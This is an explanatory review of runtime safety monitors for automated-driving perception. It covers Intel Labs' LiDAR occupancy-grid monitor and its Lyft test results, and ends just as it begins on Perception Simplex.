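# Hierarchical monitoring of perception in automated driving: layered checks on segmentation and detection

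## Dangerous perception errors and the levels at which they can be checked

Hierarchical monitoring of perception is a safety technique for automated vehicles. Several checks run alongside the software that interprets the vehicle's sensor data, each at a different point, and each raises an alarm when the software seems to have missed or misjudged something on the road. Engineers add these checks because the software relies on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. Nobody can list in advance every condition under which such a network fails, and it often fails without any sign of error. With several checks, one may catch an error that the others miss.

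An automated vehicle carries cameras, usually radar, and often LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The perception stack is the chain of software that turns their data into a description of the surroundings. One part of it, semantic segmentation, assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image or every point of a LiDAR scan. Two people standing close together may therefore appear as a single region. Another part, object detection, separates them by producing an object list, which gives the position, size, class and often the velocity of each object.

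A tracker then links the entries from one moment to the next, a planner predicts where each object will go and picks a path and speed, and a controller turns that speed into throttle or brake pressure. In a simple design the planner works from the object list alone, so an error in the list carries through to the brakes. Rules for careful driving do not help, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) points out for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe distances. The first RSS rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and no formula can guarantee that if the vehicle ahead is missing from the list.

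### A cyclist behind a van

Suppose a car travels down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A cyclist 43 m ahead rides in the same lane and direction at 5 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. A van standing at the kerb between them hides about half of her from the car's camera.

How hard must the car brake? Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, work this out from the closing speed Δv, the distance R and the delay t between sensing and braking, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For an object moving at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

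a = Δv² / (2 (R − Δv·t))

At 43 m this gives a gentle deceleration of 1.25 m/s². If the detector leaves the cyclist off the list for three seconds, she is 13 m away when she appears on it, and the car must brake at 5 m/s². Failing to report a real object in this way is called a miss, or false negative. If she appeared half a second later, she would be 8 m away and the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking.

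Much shorter gaps can also cause harm. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Part of the problem was downstream of perception, in the controller, which treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared.

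The detector might instead list the cyclist in the right place with the wrong class. The car may then still brake in time, but the planner will predict the wrong movement: it will not expect a "parked vehicle" to swing out around a pothole. (Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian, and with it her expected path.)

Errors in distance and velocity are less visible, and under the formula they are not equally serious. If the list places the cyclist 10 m too far away, the calculated demand at 43 m drops from 1.25 to 1.0 m/s², which hardly matters yet. If it gives her speed as 10 m/s instead of 5, the demand drops to 0.3 m/s², because it depends on the square of the closing speed, and the car would barely slow down.

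The last kind of error is the ghost, or false positive, which is an entry for an object that does not exist. Kaul and colleagues show an example in which AB3DMOT, a published tracker, kept a ghost 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking required for the ghost never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any single frame, but over the whole episode it added up to an unnecessary speed loss of 7.2 m/s (about 26 km/h).

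To count these errors, benchmarks match each predicted box with a true one and require a minimum overlap, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Volk and colleagues give thresholds of 0.5 for the Pascal VOC benchmark and 0.7 for KITTI, and add that the threshold also depends on the class of object. Suppose the van hid half of a slow car instead of the cyclist. A box drawn tightly around the visible half would score 0.5, which is a miss at a threshold of 0.7, though the automated vehicle would probably still brake for the car.

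### Which errors are dangerous

The usual detector scores do not reflect how dangerous an error is. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers the score exactly as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course. They ranked errors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets of recorded drives, by the braking or steering each would demand, and between 65% and 93% fell below their thresholds for a critical error. That range depends on the thresholds they chose, and in recorded drives the car cannot react to its own mistakes. Even so, the result suggests that most of the misses in a raw count matter little.

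Whether an error is dangerous depends first on where the object is. The safety-relevant zone is the area around the vehicle in which it could hit an object before it can stop or steer clear. Rearranging the formula gives the zone's approximate length. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 27 m to stop for a standing obstacle; on a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², it needs 42 m. For the cyclist, who is moving away, 13 m is enough. The zone's outline therefore changes with speed, grip and the motion of each object.

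Researchers differ on which perception errors count as dangerous. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) leaves out distant objects and those pulling away quickly, and requires the system to find at least the closest object in every lane within the zone. Volk and colleagues project all positions forward over the car's braking time plus a tenth, and call an unperceived object critical if it comes closer than the RSS distance in that period. They then weigh the miss by the likely impact speed and by whether the other party has a crumple zone, which a cyclist lacks. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) treats an object as irrelevant if it does not limit the car's set of safe actions under any of the uncertainties considered.

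*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a fourth approach, which computes every state that a road user could reach in the worst case. This is the most cautious approach, but Kaul and colleagues warn that nearly every object becomes a collision risk if one assumes the hardest braking and acceleration that vehicles are capable of. They used the bounds of typical driving instead, so a road user who does something extreme can start outside the zone they define and end up in front of the car.

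The harm from perception failures also depends on the type of road. In the probabilistic model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same rate of perception failure causes more harm in free driving than at an intersection when the car is fast, but less harm when it is slow.

### Broken parts and parts that are not good enough

A perception stack can fail because a connector works loose, a memory cell flips, or a programming fault crashes a process. ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's series of standards on functional safety in road vehicles, covers such malfunctions. It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended, which is a weak assumption for perception. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) therefore covers systems that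 work as built but are still not good enough, and it excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262.

In ISO 21448 terms, the detector's inability to recognise a half-hidden cyclist is a performance insufficiency, and the van hiding the other half is the triggering condition. The hardware is working correctly, so a hardware self-test will not detect the problem. ISO (2022) gives an example of a ghost, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Kaul and colleagues describe such braking as unnecessary and not a real danger, whereas ISO treats it as potentially hazardous. ISO's view is more convincing when a lorry is close behind, because sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

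### The monitor and its simpler question

The usual way to address performance insufficiencies is to add a monitor alongside the perception system without changing the system itself. The system that normally drives the vehicle is called the primary channel. The monitor examines the primary channel's output, inputs or inner workings, and raises an alarm or corrects the output when it classifies that output as unsafe.

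A monitor can be more trustworthy than the system it checks because its task is simpler. Buerkle and colleagues, who work at Intel Labs, compare the task to verifying the solution of a complicated equation, which is usually easier than finding it. The primary channel must identify everything in view and estimate its size and where it is going. A monitor for missed objects need only check whether something solid stands in the safety-relevant zone where the primary channel's object list shows free road. *Perception Simplex* (2022) reduces the requirement for avoiding a collision to two items, the obstacle's distance within known error bounds and a line on the road that the car must not cross, so the obstacle's class and exact dimensions are not needed. A smaller task also allows simpler algorithms, which engineers can analyse and run on the less powerful computers that have safety certification.

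Simple monitors have a limit, which *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with an emergency brake. A laser measurement alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow down. A car that stops for both is hard to use. A monitor that can tell them apart probably needs its own neural network, which removes most of the simplicity.

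A car can measure its engine temperature directly, but it has no instrument that directly measures whether a cyclist is there. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, conclude that every check on perception must therefore be indirect, relying on redundant sensors, knowledge of the physical world, consistency over time, or the way the network reached its decision.

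### Five places for a monitor

The earliest place to check is the sensor input, before the network processes it. A monitor here compares each incoming image with what normal images look like. Ferreira and colleagues find that such methods are good at spotting defective sensors, water droplets, darkness or bad weather, but poor at spotting unfamiliar kinds of object. The picture of the half-hidden cyclist is sharp and well lit, so an input monitor would most likely pass it.

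A monitor can also check the network's internal activations, the values its artificial neurons take as it processes an image. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that records which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off for each training image and stores each pattern as a string of ones and zeros. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm when a pattern differs from every stored one in more than a few digits. The check is therefore specific to the network driving the car. However, an unfamiliar pattern only suggests an error. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors, and they find no agreement on which layer to monitor.

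The output is the easiest thing to inspect. A monitor can flag an object that flickers in and out of successive frames, or a pedestrian the size of a bus. It can also check the network's confidence, though raw confidence is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing; for about 4,000 of them, it assigned a digit a probability above 0.95. None of these checks can catch a cyclist the detector never lists, because there is no flicker, size or confidence value to examine.

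Comparing several modules can get round this. If LiDAR points lie where the list shows an empty lane, one of the two is wrong. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe a version with two cameras. Software transfers each detected object from one camera's view to the other's, and an object without a counterpart counts as a possible miss. Such comparisons work well for geometry but help little with class, since a LiDAR return carries no label. A contradiction alone also does not show which module is wrong. Fog that blinds both sensors, or a gap in the training data of both networks, can make both modules wrongly report an empty road, leaving no contradiction to detect.

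The broadest level of monitoring covers the driving situation, including the place, weather and traffic, and whether these all fall within the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which a robot had a record of its pedestrian detector's performance at each location and could operate autonomously only where the predicted performance was good enough. Such a monitor can warn before any error occurs, but it cannot detect whether the system has missed a particular cyclist behind a van.

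The performance of these monitors is less certain than it appears from individual papers. Ferreira and colleagues report conflicting results across the literature, and when some of these researchers re-tested several published methods, they got worse results than the original papers reported.

### Misses, false alarms and time

A monitor's rates of missed errors and false alarms are informative only together, because a monitor can miss no errors by raising an alarm in every frame, or avoid all false alarms by never raising one. Between these extremes, reducing one rate usually increases the other. Buerkle and colleagues note that false alarms lead to frequent, unwanted braking. At ten frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so false alarms in just 1% of them affect 360 frames an hour, though there are fewer separate incidents if the alarms cluster.

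One remedy is to wait until an alarm has persisted for several frames, but this uses up the time the alarm is meant to save. Cheng and colleagues warn that if the delay is too long, even full braking will not prevent the collision. In the example, waiting three frames when the cyclist is 13 m away brings the car 3 m closer and raises the required braking from 5 to about 7 m/s².

### After the alarm

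The mildest response is to correct the output, for instance by adding the missing obstacle to the detector's list. The car then brakes for a missed cyclist as if the detector had found her. This correction requires her position, which the monitor can get from a comparison with LiDAR but not from an alarm that only flags the image as unfamiliar.

Another response is to switch to a second channel that does not depend on the suspect component. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as the most widely used approach in principle, but hard to apply to perception because few simple controllers can drive through traffic without a neural network to interpret the scene. They find that in practice the fallback is often a human driver or an emergency stop. A human driver may need longer to take over than the situation allows, and driverless taxis do not have one.

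Slowing down requires less information from the monitor because the vehicle can do it without knowing the object's position. Reducing speed from 15 m/s to 10 m/s shortens the stopping distance for a stationary obstacle (again at 5 m/s²) from 27 m to 13 m, so fewer of the detector's errors lie inside the safety-relevant zone. This response suits an alarm that doesn't identify a specific object, such as one about a dirty lens or an unfamiliar street.

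The last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle in a safe state. Whether a stop is safe depends on the road. Stopping at the kerb of a city street is usually safe, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking on a highway may be unsafe.

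## Intel Labs' hierarchical LiDAR monitor

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Intel Labs in Germany developed a series of monitors that compare the detector's object list with a map built directly from LiDAR points. The map is an occupancy grid, which divides the ground around the car into square cells and records the probability that each cell contains something solid. An occupied cell that no listed object covers suggests a miss, and a listed object over empty cells suggests a ghost.

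### One monitor for the planner, another for the object list

*Towards Online Environment Model Verification* (Buerkle, Oboril and Scholl, 2020) began the series with two monitors. One uses an occupancy grid to check the object list, and the other uses RSS, a set of safe-distance formulas, to check what the planner does with that list.

RSS does not choose the car's path in this arrangement. Its formulas take positions and speeds from the object list and give the smallest gap that still lets the car stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. When the listed gap is smaller than that, RSS demands braking, whatever the planner had intended. This protects the car against planning mistakes but not against errors in the list, and Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, state which distance errors get past RSS. If d_real is the true distance to the vehicle ahead, d_per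 the distance on the object list and d_RSS the distance that RSS requires, the dangerous case is

d_per > d_RSS > d_real

Suppose RSS requires a gap of 30 m and the true gap is 25 m. If the list gives 28 m, the distance is wrong but RSS still requires braking. If the list gives 35 m, RSS does not require braking. A missing object is the extreme case, in which d_per is infinite.

The patent application *Occupancy Verification Device and Method* (Buerkle and Oboril, 2020) describes what appears to be the same grid monitor. Its software marks the cells that each listed object covers and then computes two numbers. In the formulas below, P is the probability that a cell is occupied, and c is 1 if a given object covers the cell and 0 otherwise.

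consistency of an object = the largest value of c · P over all cells

conflict of a cell = the smallest value of (1 − c) · P over all objects

If the cell where the cyclist rides has a P of 0.9, its conflict is 0.9 when no listed object covers it and zero when one does. The monitor treats a cell with high conflict as a miss and an object with low consistency as a ghost. It deletes ghosts and adds a new object for every conflicting cell, so a missed van appears in the list as a cluster of small boxes. The safety module that receives the list needs only the nearest point of an obstacle, which a cluster provides just as well as a single box.

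Buerkle and Oboril tested this by deleting every object from the list. The monitor flagged the missing objects immediately but took slightly longer to recover their velocities, which it estimated by tracking occupied cells over time.

### Checking distance and speed

Tracking the cells took too much computing power for the simpler processors that can be safety-certified. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) therefore switched to a static grid of half-metre cells covering 100 by 100 metres. A static grid shows where an object is but not how fast it moves, so they added plausibility checks for speed. These checks use no sensor data of their own and test whether a real object could have moved as its successive entries on the list imply.

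The researchers wanted the monitor to detect a position error of about 1 m, which could put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and a speed error of about 3 m/s, the typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

The grid handles position. If the list places the cyclist too far away, her real LiDAR points fall outside her listed box and their cells come into conflict. The smallest shift that the grid is certain to reveal is

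√2 × (cell size + safety margin) + allowance for measurement error

The factor √2 covers the worst case, a shift along a cell's diagonal. With half-metre cells and the chosen margin of 0.1 m, the first term comes to 0.85 m. Shifts towards the car are harder to detect because the box may still cover the real points. The researchers accept this because underestimating the distance makes the car drive more cautiously.

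The plausibility checks calculate an object's turn rate and acceleration from two successive entries and predict its position. They raise an alarm if the object turned more than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, accelerated or braked at more than 7 m/s², or ended up farther from the predicted position than measurement errors can explain.

The monitor detects a sudden speed error more easily than one that is present in every frame. If the cyclist rides at 5 m/s and her listed speed jumps to 10 m/s within a tenth of a second, the implied acceleration is 50 m/s², and the monitor raises an alarm. The smallest jump it can detect is 7 m/s² times the interval, plus √2 times the uncertainty of a speed measurement, or about 2.1 m/s here if that uncertainty is 1 m/s. But if the list gives her speed as 10 m/s in every frame, the implied acceleration is zero. The only remaining sign of the error is that she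 repeatedly appears half a metre short of her predicted position, and ordinary measurement error can hide a gap that small.

The researchers tested the monitor by inserting errors into the true object list from CARLA, a driving simulator. They used two scenes, a residential street with pedestrians crossing at random and an intersection with mixed traffic. Each contained more than 1,000 object states.

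| Inserted error | Grid check | Plausibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | finds over 90% from 0.7 m upwards (0.4 m with 0.2 m cells) | cannot detect it |
| Occasional position offset | similar, but about 90% at best at the intersection | finds over 95% above 0.4 m |
| Constant speed error | cannot detect it | reliable only above 6 m/s |
| Occasional speed error | cannot detect it | reliable above 2 m/s |

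False alarms were rare. In the pedestrian scene, the grid check produced none until the noise in the object positions reached about 0.3 m, and the plausibility checks' false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. The two checks took about 18 and 13 milliseconds on an Intel Atom, a modest processor that the researchers consider a candidate for certified hardware. That is fast enough, since new sensor data typically arrives every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

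The monitor met its target for position but not for constant speed errors, where its threshold of 6 m/s is twice the target. So it would probably miss a constant error of 5 m/s in the cyclist's speed, which made the car barely slow down in the earlier example. A tracker with a systematic bias would produce this kind of error.

The tests were also easier than real use in one respect, because each corrupted list was otherwise perfect, while a real detector makes several kinds of error at once, some lasting many frames. The plausibility checks got worse as the researchers inserted position errors more often, since frequent errors start to look like constant ones. In a further test on real LiDAR data from nuScenes, again with artificial position errors, the grid check levelled off at around 90% because other things hid some of the labelled objects from the laser.

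### From laser points to an obstacle score

Both of these monitors assumed that the LiDAR points from the road surface had already been removed. This filtering is difficult because removing too few points makes the road look like an obstacle, so the car brakes unnecessarily, while removing too many may delete a real obstacle such as a cyclist. Buerkle and colleagues focused their 2022 monitor on this problem. They call the monitor hierarchical because a geometric filter takes precedence over two learned filters, which affect only the points that the geometric filter leaves in doubt.

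The design assumes that every relevant object in view reflects at least a few laser pulses. Buerkle and colleagues checked this on recordings of real drives published by Lyft. More than 99.8% of the relevant objects contained more than two LiDAR points, and the few with none were completely hidden. Perception Simplex tries to turn the same assumption into a guarantee with stated limits.

The monitor begins by arranging the points as an image. LiDAR data may arrive as an unsorted list, in which the software cannot tell which points are neighbours. For a point x metres ahead, y metres to the left and z metres up, measured from the sensor, two angles give its column and row:

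horizontal angle = arctan(y, x)

vertical angle = arctan(z, √(x² + y²))

This produces a depth image, whose pixels store distances, and a height image. The car moves while the laser sweeps round, so two points sometimes land on the same pixel. The software then keeps the nearer one, so it never overstates the distance to an obstacle.

Next, the software looks for the road. The lowest row of the height image comes from the lowest laser beam, which normally hits the road close to the car. Starting there, the software moves up the image and measures the slope between each point and the next. As long as the slope stays below 5 degrees, a rise of about 9 cm per metre, it treats the points as road. At the back of another car, the slope becomes much steeper. The software marks an obstacle there and takes the height of the last point before it as the height of the road.

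This rule is weakest for low objects. If two neighbouring beams land 1.5 m apart and the farther one hits the top edge of a plank 10 cm high, the slope between them is less than 4 degrees, so the rule classifies the plank as road.

The monitor then uses the road height to give each point an obstacle score, P_O, between 0 and 1. Points on the road score 0, as do points high enough for the car to drive under, such as those on a bridge. Points score 1 if they are clearly above the road but too low for the car to drive under. For points just above the road, the score depends on the slope. The half-hidden cyclist's visible shoulder would therefore score 1, while the bottom of her wheel would score less.

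### Learned scores for doubtful points

The first learned filter is a neural network that estimates from LiDAR data which parts of the surroundings contain an object. Its design follows the LiDAR detector PointPillars, but it outputs a grid of 512 by 512 cells instead of boxes. The grid extends about 82 m in every direction, so each cell is 32 cm wide. Empty cells outnumbered occupied ones by roughly 50 to 1 in the training data, so a network that always predicted "empty" would have been right about 98% of the time. To keep the network from learning to do this, the researchers made errors on occupied cells count fifty times as much.

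Each LiDAR point then takes the value of the cell it falls in as its objectness score, P_N ("objectiveness" in the paper). The lookup ignores height, so points on a branch and on the road directly beneath it receive the same P_N.

The other learned filter uses the camera. A ready-made segmentation network labels every pixel, and the software projects each LiDAR point onto the labelled image. The segmentation score, P_S, combines the pixel that the point lands on with its eight neighbours:

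P_S = 0.5 × (own pixel) + 0.1 × (each of the 4 side neighbours) + 0.025 × (each of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

A pixel counts as 1 if its class is relevant, such as car or person, and as 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1. The researchers include the neighbours because segmentation is often imprecise at the edges of objects. A point in the middle of the cyclist's jacket scores 1. At the edge of her sleeve, where the three pixels on one side show a wall, the score is 0.85. If the network mislabels the point's own pixel, the score cannot exceed 0.5 even when all eight neighbours are correct.

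### The fusion rule

The monitor keeps a LiDAR point if at least one of these conditions holds, and removes it otherwise:

- P_O is above 0.9.
- P_O is above 0.5, P_S is above 0.7 and P_N is above 0.2.
- P_O is above 0.5 and P_N is above 0.6.
- P_O is above 0.5 and P_S is above 0.9.

Buerkle and colleagues call the condition on P_O alone "overlook prevention". It keeps any point that geometry marks as a clear obstacle, even if both networks give that point a score of zero.

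A point on the cyclist's lower leg might have a P_O of 0.6, a P_S of 0.8 and a P_N of 0.3. Neither geometry alone nor a single learned score is enough to keep it. The two learned scores together meet the condition that requires a P_S above 0.7 and a P_N above 0.2, so the monitor keeps the point. A point with a P_O of 0.4 fails all four conditions, so the monitor removes it even if both networks classify it as part of a person with full confidence.

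The networks therefore cannot delete a clear obstacle or mark a point as an obstacle if the geometric rule scores it at 0.5 or less. Buerkle and colleagues stress the protection against deletion because it is their answer to the objection that a monitor containing neural networks inherits their weaknesses. However, the networks also cannot correct some geometric mistakes. If the slope rule classifies the plank as road, the monitor will not report it, even if it is clearly visible in the camera image.

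Between 0.5 and 0.9, the networks' outputs do determine which points are kept, and the protection is weaker than the paper suggests. If both networks fail to recognise an unusual object, its doubtful points are discarded, although a purely geometric threshold of 0.5 would have kept them. The primary channel in the experiments was PointPillars itself, and the objectness network may well fail on the same objects because it has a similar design and was trained on the same recordings. Only the camera network could then keep the point, and it would need a P_S above 0.9. Under the weights above, this requires a relevant label on the point's own pixel, all four side neighbours and at least one diagonal neighbour, so points near the edge of an object, or on something only a pixel or two wide, cannot qualify.

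The monitor adds the remaining points to an occupancy grid like the one from 2021. Each point raises the probability that its cell is occupied, so single stray reflections affect the result less. The monitor then compares the grid with the object list as before and outputs a corrected list.

A recovered object has a position but no class, and the static grid cannot provide its speed. A planner may have to assume the worst case, that the object is stationary. For the cyclist at 36 m, this raises the required braking from 1.5 to 3.6 m/s², which is firmer than necessary but still far below an emergency stop.

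### Results on the Lyft recordings

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on about 5% of the frames from each Lyft scene. They counted only the 3,046 objects on the road within 36 m ahead of the car and 8.5 m to either side, the area their earlier work defines as safety-relevant. A car travelling at 15 m/s can stop within 36 m on a dry road, but not on the slippery road in the earlier example.

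PointPillars gives every box a confidence value and discards boxes below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more ghosts, and raising it produces more misses. The researchers ran the detector at five thresholds, first alone and then with the monitor correcting its list of boxes.

| Confidence threshold | Misses, PointPillars alone | False positives, PointPillars alone | Misses, with monitor | False positives, with monitor |
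|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

With the detector's threshold at 0.3, the monitor cuts misses from 34 to 4 but raises false positives from 45 to 85. Most of the 34 missed objects were partly or wholly hidden and, in the researchers' view, harmless, but one was a cyclist in plain view. The detector was also very sensitive to the threshold. In one scene, raising it by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly ahead. With the monitor in place, the choice of threshold no longer affects the number of misses. At the lowest threshold, the monitor also reduces false positives, because it removes more than it adds.

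The researchers also tested the filters without PointPillars, which shows how much each contributes. When they kept every point with a P_O above 0.5, the grid missed 4 objects but produced 539 false positives. Keeping only points above 0.9 gave 15 misses and 41 false positives. Adding the objectness network to this stricter setting reduced the misses to 9 with no additional false positives. Adding segmentation too reduced the misses to 4 but raised the false positives to 59.

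The learned filters thus match the low miss count of the sensitive geometric setting with about a ninth of its false positives. But overlook prevention alone missed 15 objects, and 11 of these were found because at least one neural network recognised them.

The corrected list misses four objects at every threshold. Any object the grid finds ends up on that list, so these four must be the same objects that the grid misses on its own. Buerkle and colleagues conclude that the monitor caught everything PointPillars missed. For that to be true, PointPillars would have to find all four objects and the monitor would have to delete them as ghosts, which is hard to believe at a threshold of 0.8, where PointPillars missed 542 objects. More likely, both systems missed at least some of the four, and at a threshold of 0.3 the monitor recovered at least 30 of the 34 objects PointPillars missed, but perhaps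 not all. Either way, PointPillars added no objects to those the grid had already found. It contributed classes and dimensions, which the grid does not provide.

### What counts as a false alarm and as a detection

The paper gives the monitor's false alarm rate as under 2%. This rate is the share of reported objects that are not real, or one minus the precision. For the filters alone, 59 of 3,101 reports were false, or 1.9%. For the filters combined with PointPillars, the rate is 2.7% at a threshold of 0.3 and 5.6% at 0.1.

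These percentages don't measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily. Oboril and colleagues report that the Lyft dataset has 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours of driving. If the monitor was tested on 5% of those same frames, the test covered about 1,260 frames, or roughly four minutes. The 85 false positives at a threshold of 0.3 would then average one for every 15 frames, which is a lot for a system that may brake in response.

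The true number of unnecessary braking events could be much lower, because one false positive can last for several frames and many would not cause braking. The researchers traced the errors to bushes at the edge of the road, inaccurate maps, low branches and spray behind another car. Spray would only make the car keep a slightly longer distance, and a low branch may be worth avoiding anyway. Some of the false positives may be real objects that nobody had labelled. The paper reports no test in a moving vehicle or on continuous recordings, either of which could have shown how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

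The standard for a detection was lenient. A box from PointPillars counted as correct if it overlapped the true box at all, and the grid counted as detecting an object if a single occupied cell touched it. This suits a monitor that only has to detect that something is there, but it hides errors in distance. A box that starts 4 m too far away still overlaps a 10 m lorry and counts as a detection, although the car would brake too late. The grid is less prone to this error because laser pulses hit the near side of an object first.

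### Shared recordings and a shared sensor

The test frames came from the same scenes as the training frames. Lyft recorded five frames per second, so a test frame may have been taken only a fifth of a second from a training frame, on the same street, in the same weather and often with the same cars in view. The training data for both PointPillars and the objectness network therefore included nearly everything in the test. PointPillars would probably miss more objects on an unfamiliar street. The geometric filter needs no training and should be less affected, but the experiment does not show this.

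The researchers also picked the values of several settings, including the neighbour weights and the fusion thresholds, that gave the best results in their experiments. The paper mentions no separate data for choosing them. If the researchers used the test frames, the final scores somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

A more basic weakness is that PointPillars, the geometric filter and the objectness network all depend on the same LiDAR. Dirt on it could leave both the list and the grid empty in the same direction, so they would not contradict each other. The camera cannot help, because the segmentation filter only scores existing LiDAR points. Buerkle and colleagues acknowledge that a finished vehicle should use other types of sensor in parallel. A camera-based primary channel would make the comparison more independent, but they did not test one.

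It is also unclear whether the 2022 monitor can still run on certified hardware. The 2021 version ran on a small processor because it consisted of simple arithmetic. The 2022 version adds two neural networks, and the paper gives no running times.

The researchers looked at the images of the four objects that the monitor still missed and judged the misses harmless. Each object was heavily hidden, and the monitor had detected another car between it and the test vehicle. This argument is convincing for a car in a queue, since the test vehicle would hit the nearer car first, but it would be less convincing for a pedestrian, who can step out from behind the nearer car. If hidden objects do not count against the monitor, most of PointPillars' 34 misses should not count either.

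The test may have contained only one or two dangerous misses. Oboril and colleagues ran a PointPillars detector on the full 1.4 hours of Lyft data and counted only misses that could lead to serious injury, on the pessimistic assumption that the vehicle ahead was standing still. They found three, lasting 17 frames in total. A 5% sample would contain about one such frame, which fits the single cyclist in plain view. They also calculated that an automated car on German highways can match human drivers only if severe misses occur no more than once in about 20,000 hours. Four minutes of data is far too little to show that. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, which Buerkle and Oboril wrote with others three years later, cites the monitor among existing safety concepts and states that none of them guarantees freedom from accidents.

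## Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

The Intel monitor relies on an observation from recorded drives that almost every relevant object in view reflects at least a few laser pulses. Researchers at the University of Illinois and partner universities designed Perception Simplex to replace that observation with a guarantee. It includes a formula for the minimum height at which a laser-based check will always detect an obstacle, and another for the maximum speed at which the car can still stop before hitting it. The design adapts an older idea from control engineering.

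### Sha's Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at Illinois, published the idea behind his Simplex architecture in 2001 in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast program if a small, verified component stops it from adding, deleting or changing items, then checks in a single pass that the finished list is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct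 whatever the fast program does.

Vehicles are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is a decision module that accepts a command if the vehicle would stay within the range of states in which a simple, verified controller can keep it stable. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate controller for normal flight and a simpler one based on control laws from the older 747. Under the elaborate controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the simpler one can handle. *S3A* (2012) lists remote-controlled cars and pacemakers among the other applications. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the decision module hands control back once the system is safe and stable.

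*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The design therefore does not protect against perception errors. If a stopped lorry is missing from the object list, the decision module will accept a command to drive straight on, and the simple controller will not brake either.

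### A safety layer for missed obstacles

Perception Simplex divides the car's software into two layers. The mission layer is the primary channel and contains the complete self-driving software. The researchers used Apollo 5.0, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. The safety layer is the monitor and consists of a short piece of decision logic and Depth Clustering, a published algorithm that finds obstacles in LiDAR data by geometry alone. Depth Clustering can process about 170,000 laser points in 40 milliseconds on one processor core of a small embedded computer, so it can run on hardware much closer to what engineers can certify than the hardware a large neural network needs.

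The safety layer checks only for obstacles that exist but are missing from the mission layer's list. The researchers chose this fault because it recurred in the fatal crashes they surveyed. Whenever either layer updates its obstacles, the decision logic goes through those that Depth Clustering has found and skips any that the mission layer's list already covers. For each of the others, it calculates whether the obstacle and the car could collide before the car can stop, allowing for the obstacle's maximum acceleration. If they could, the car brakes. The safety layer also imposes a speed limit at all times, which the braking calculation below explains.

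Once the mission layer lists the obstacle, the safety layer releases the brakes. *Perception Simplex* gives the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. While the deer is missing from the list, the safety layer brakes, which lowers the impact speed and gives the mission layer more time to detect it. When the deer appears on the list, the safety layer stops braking, even if a collision follows. *Perception Simplex* argues that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and that the safety layer cannot compare the two. But this means that the safety layer does not check for a bad plan based on a correct list. The earlier Intel design covered that case with its RSS monitor.

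### Why the obstacle's class is unnecessary

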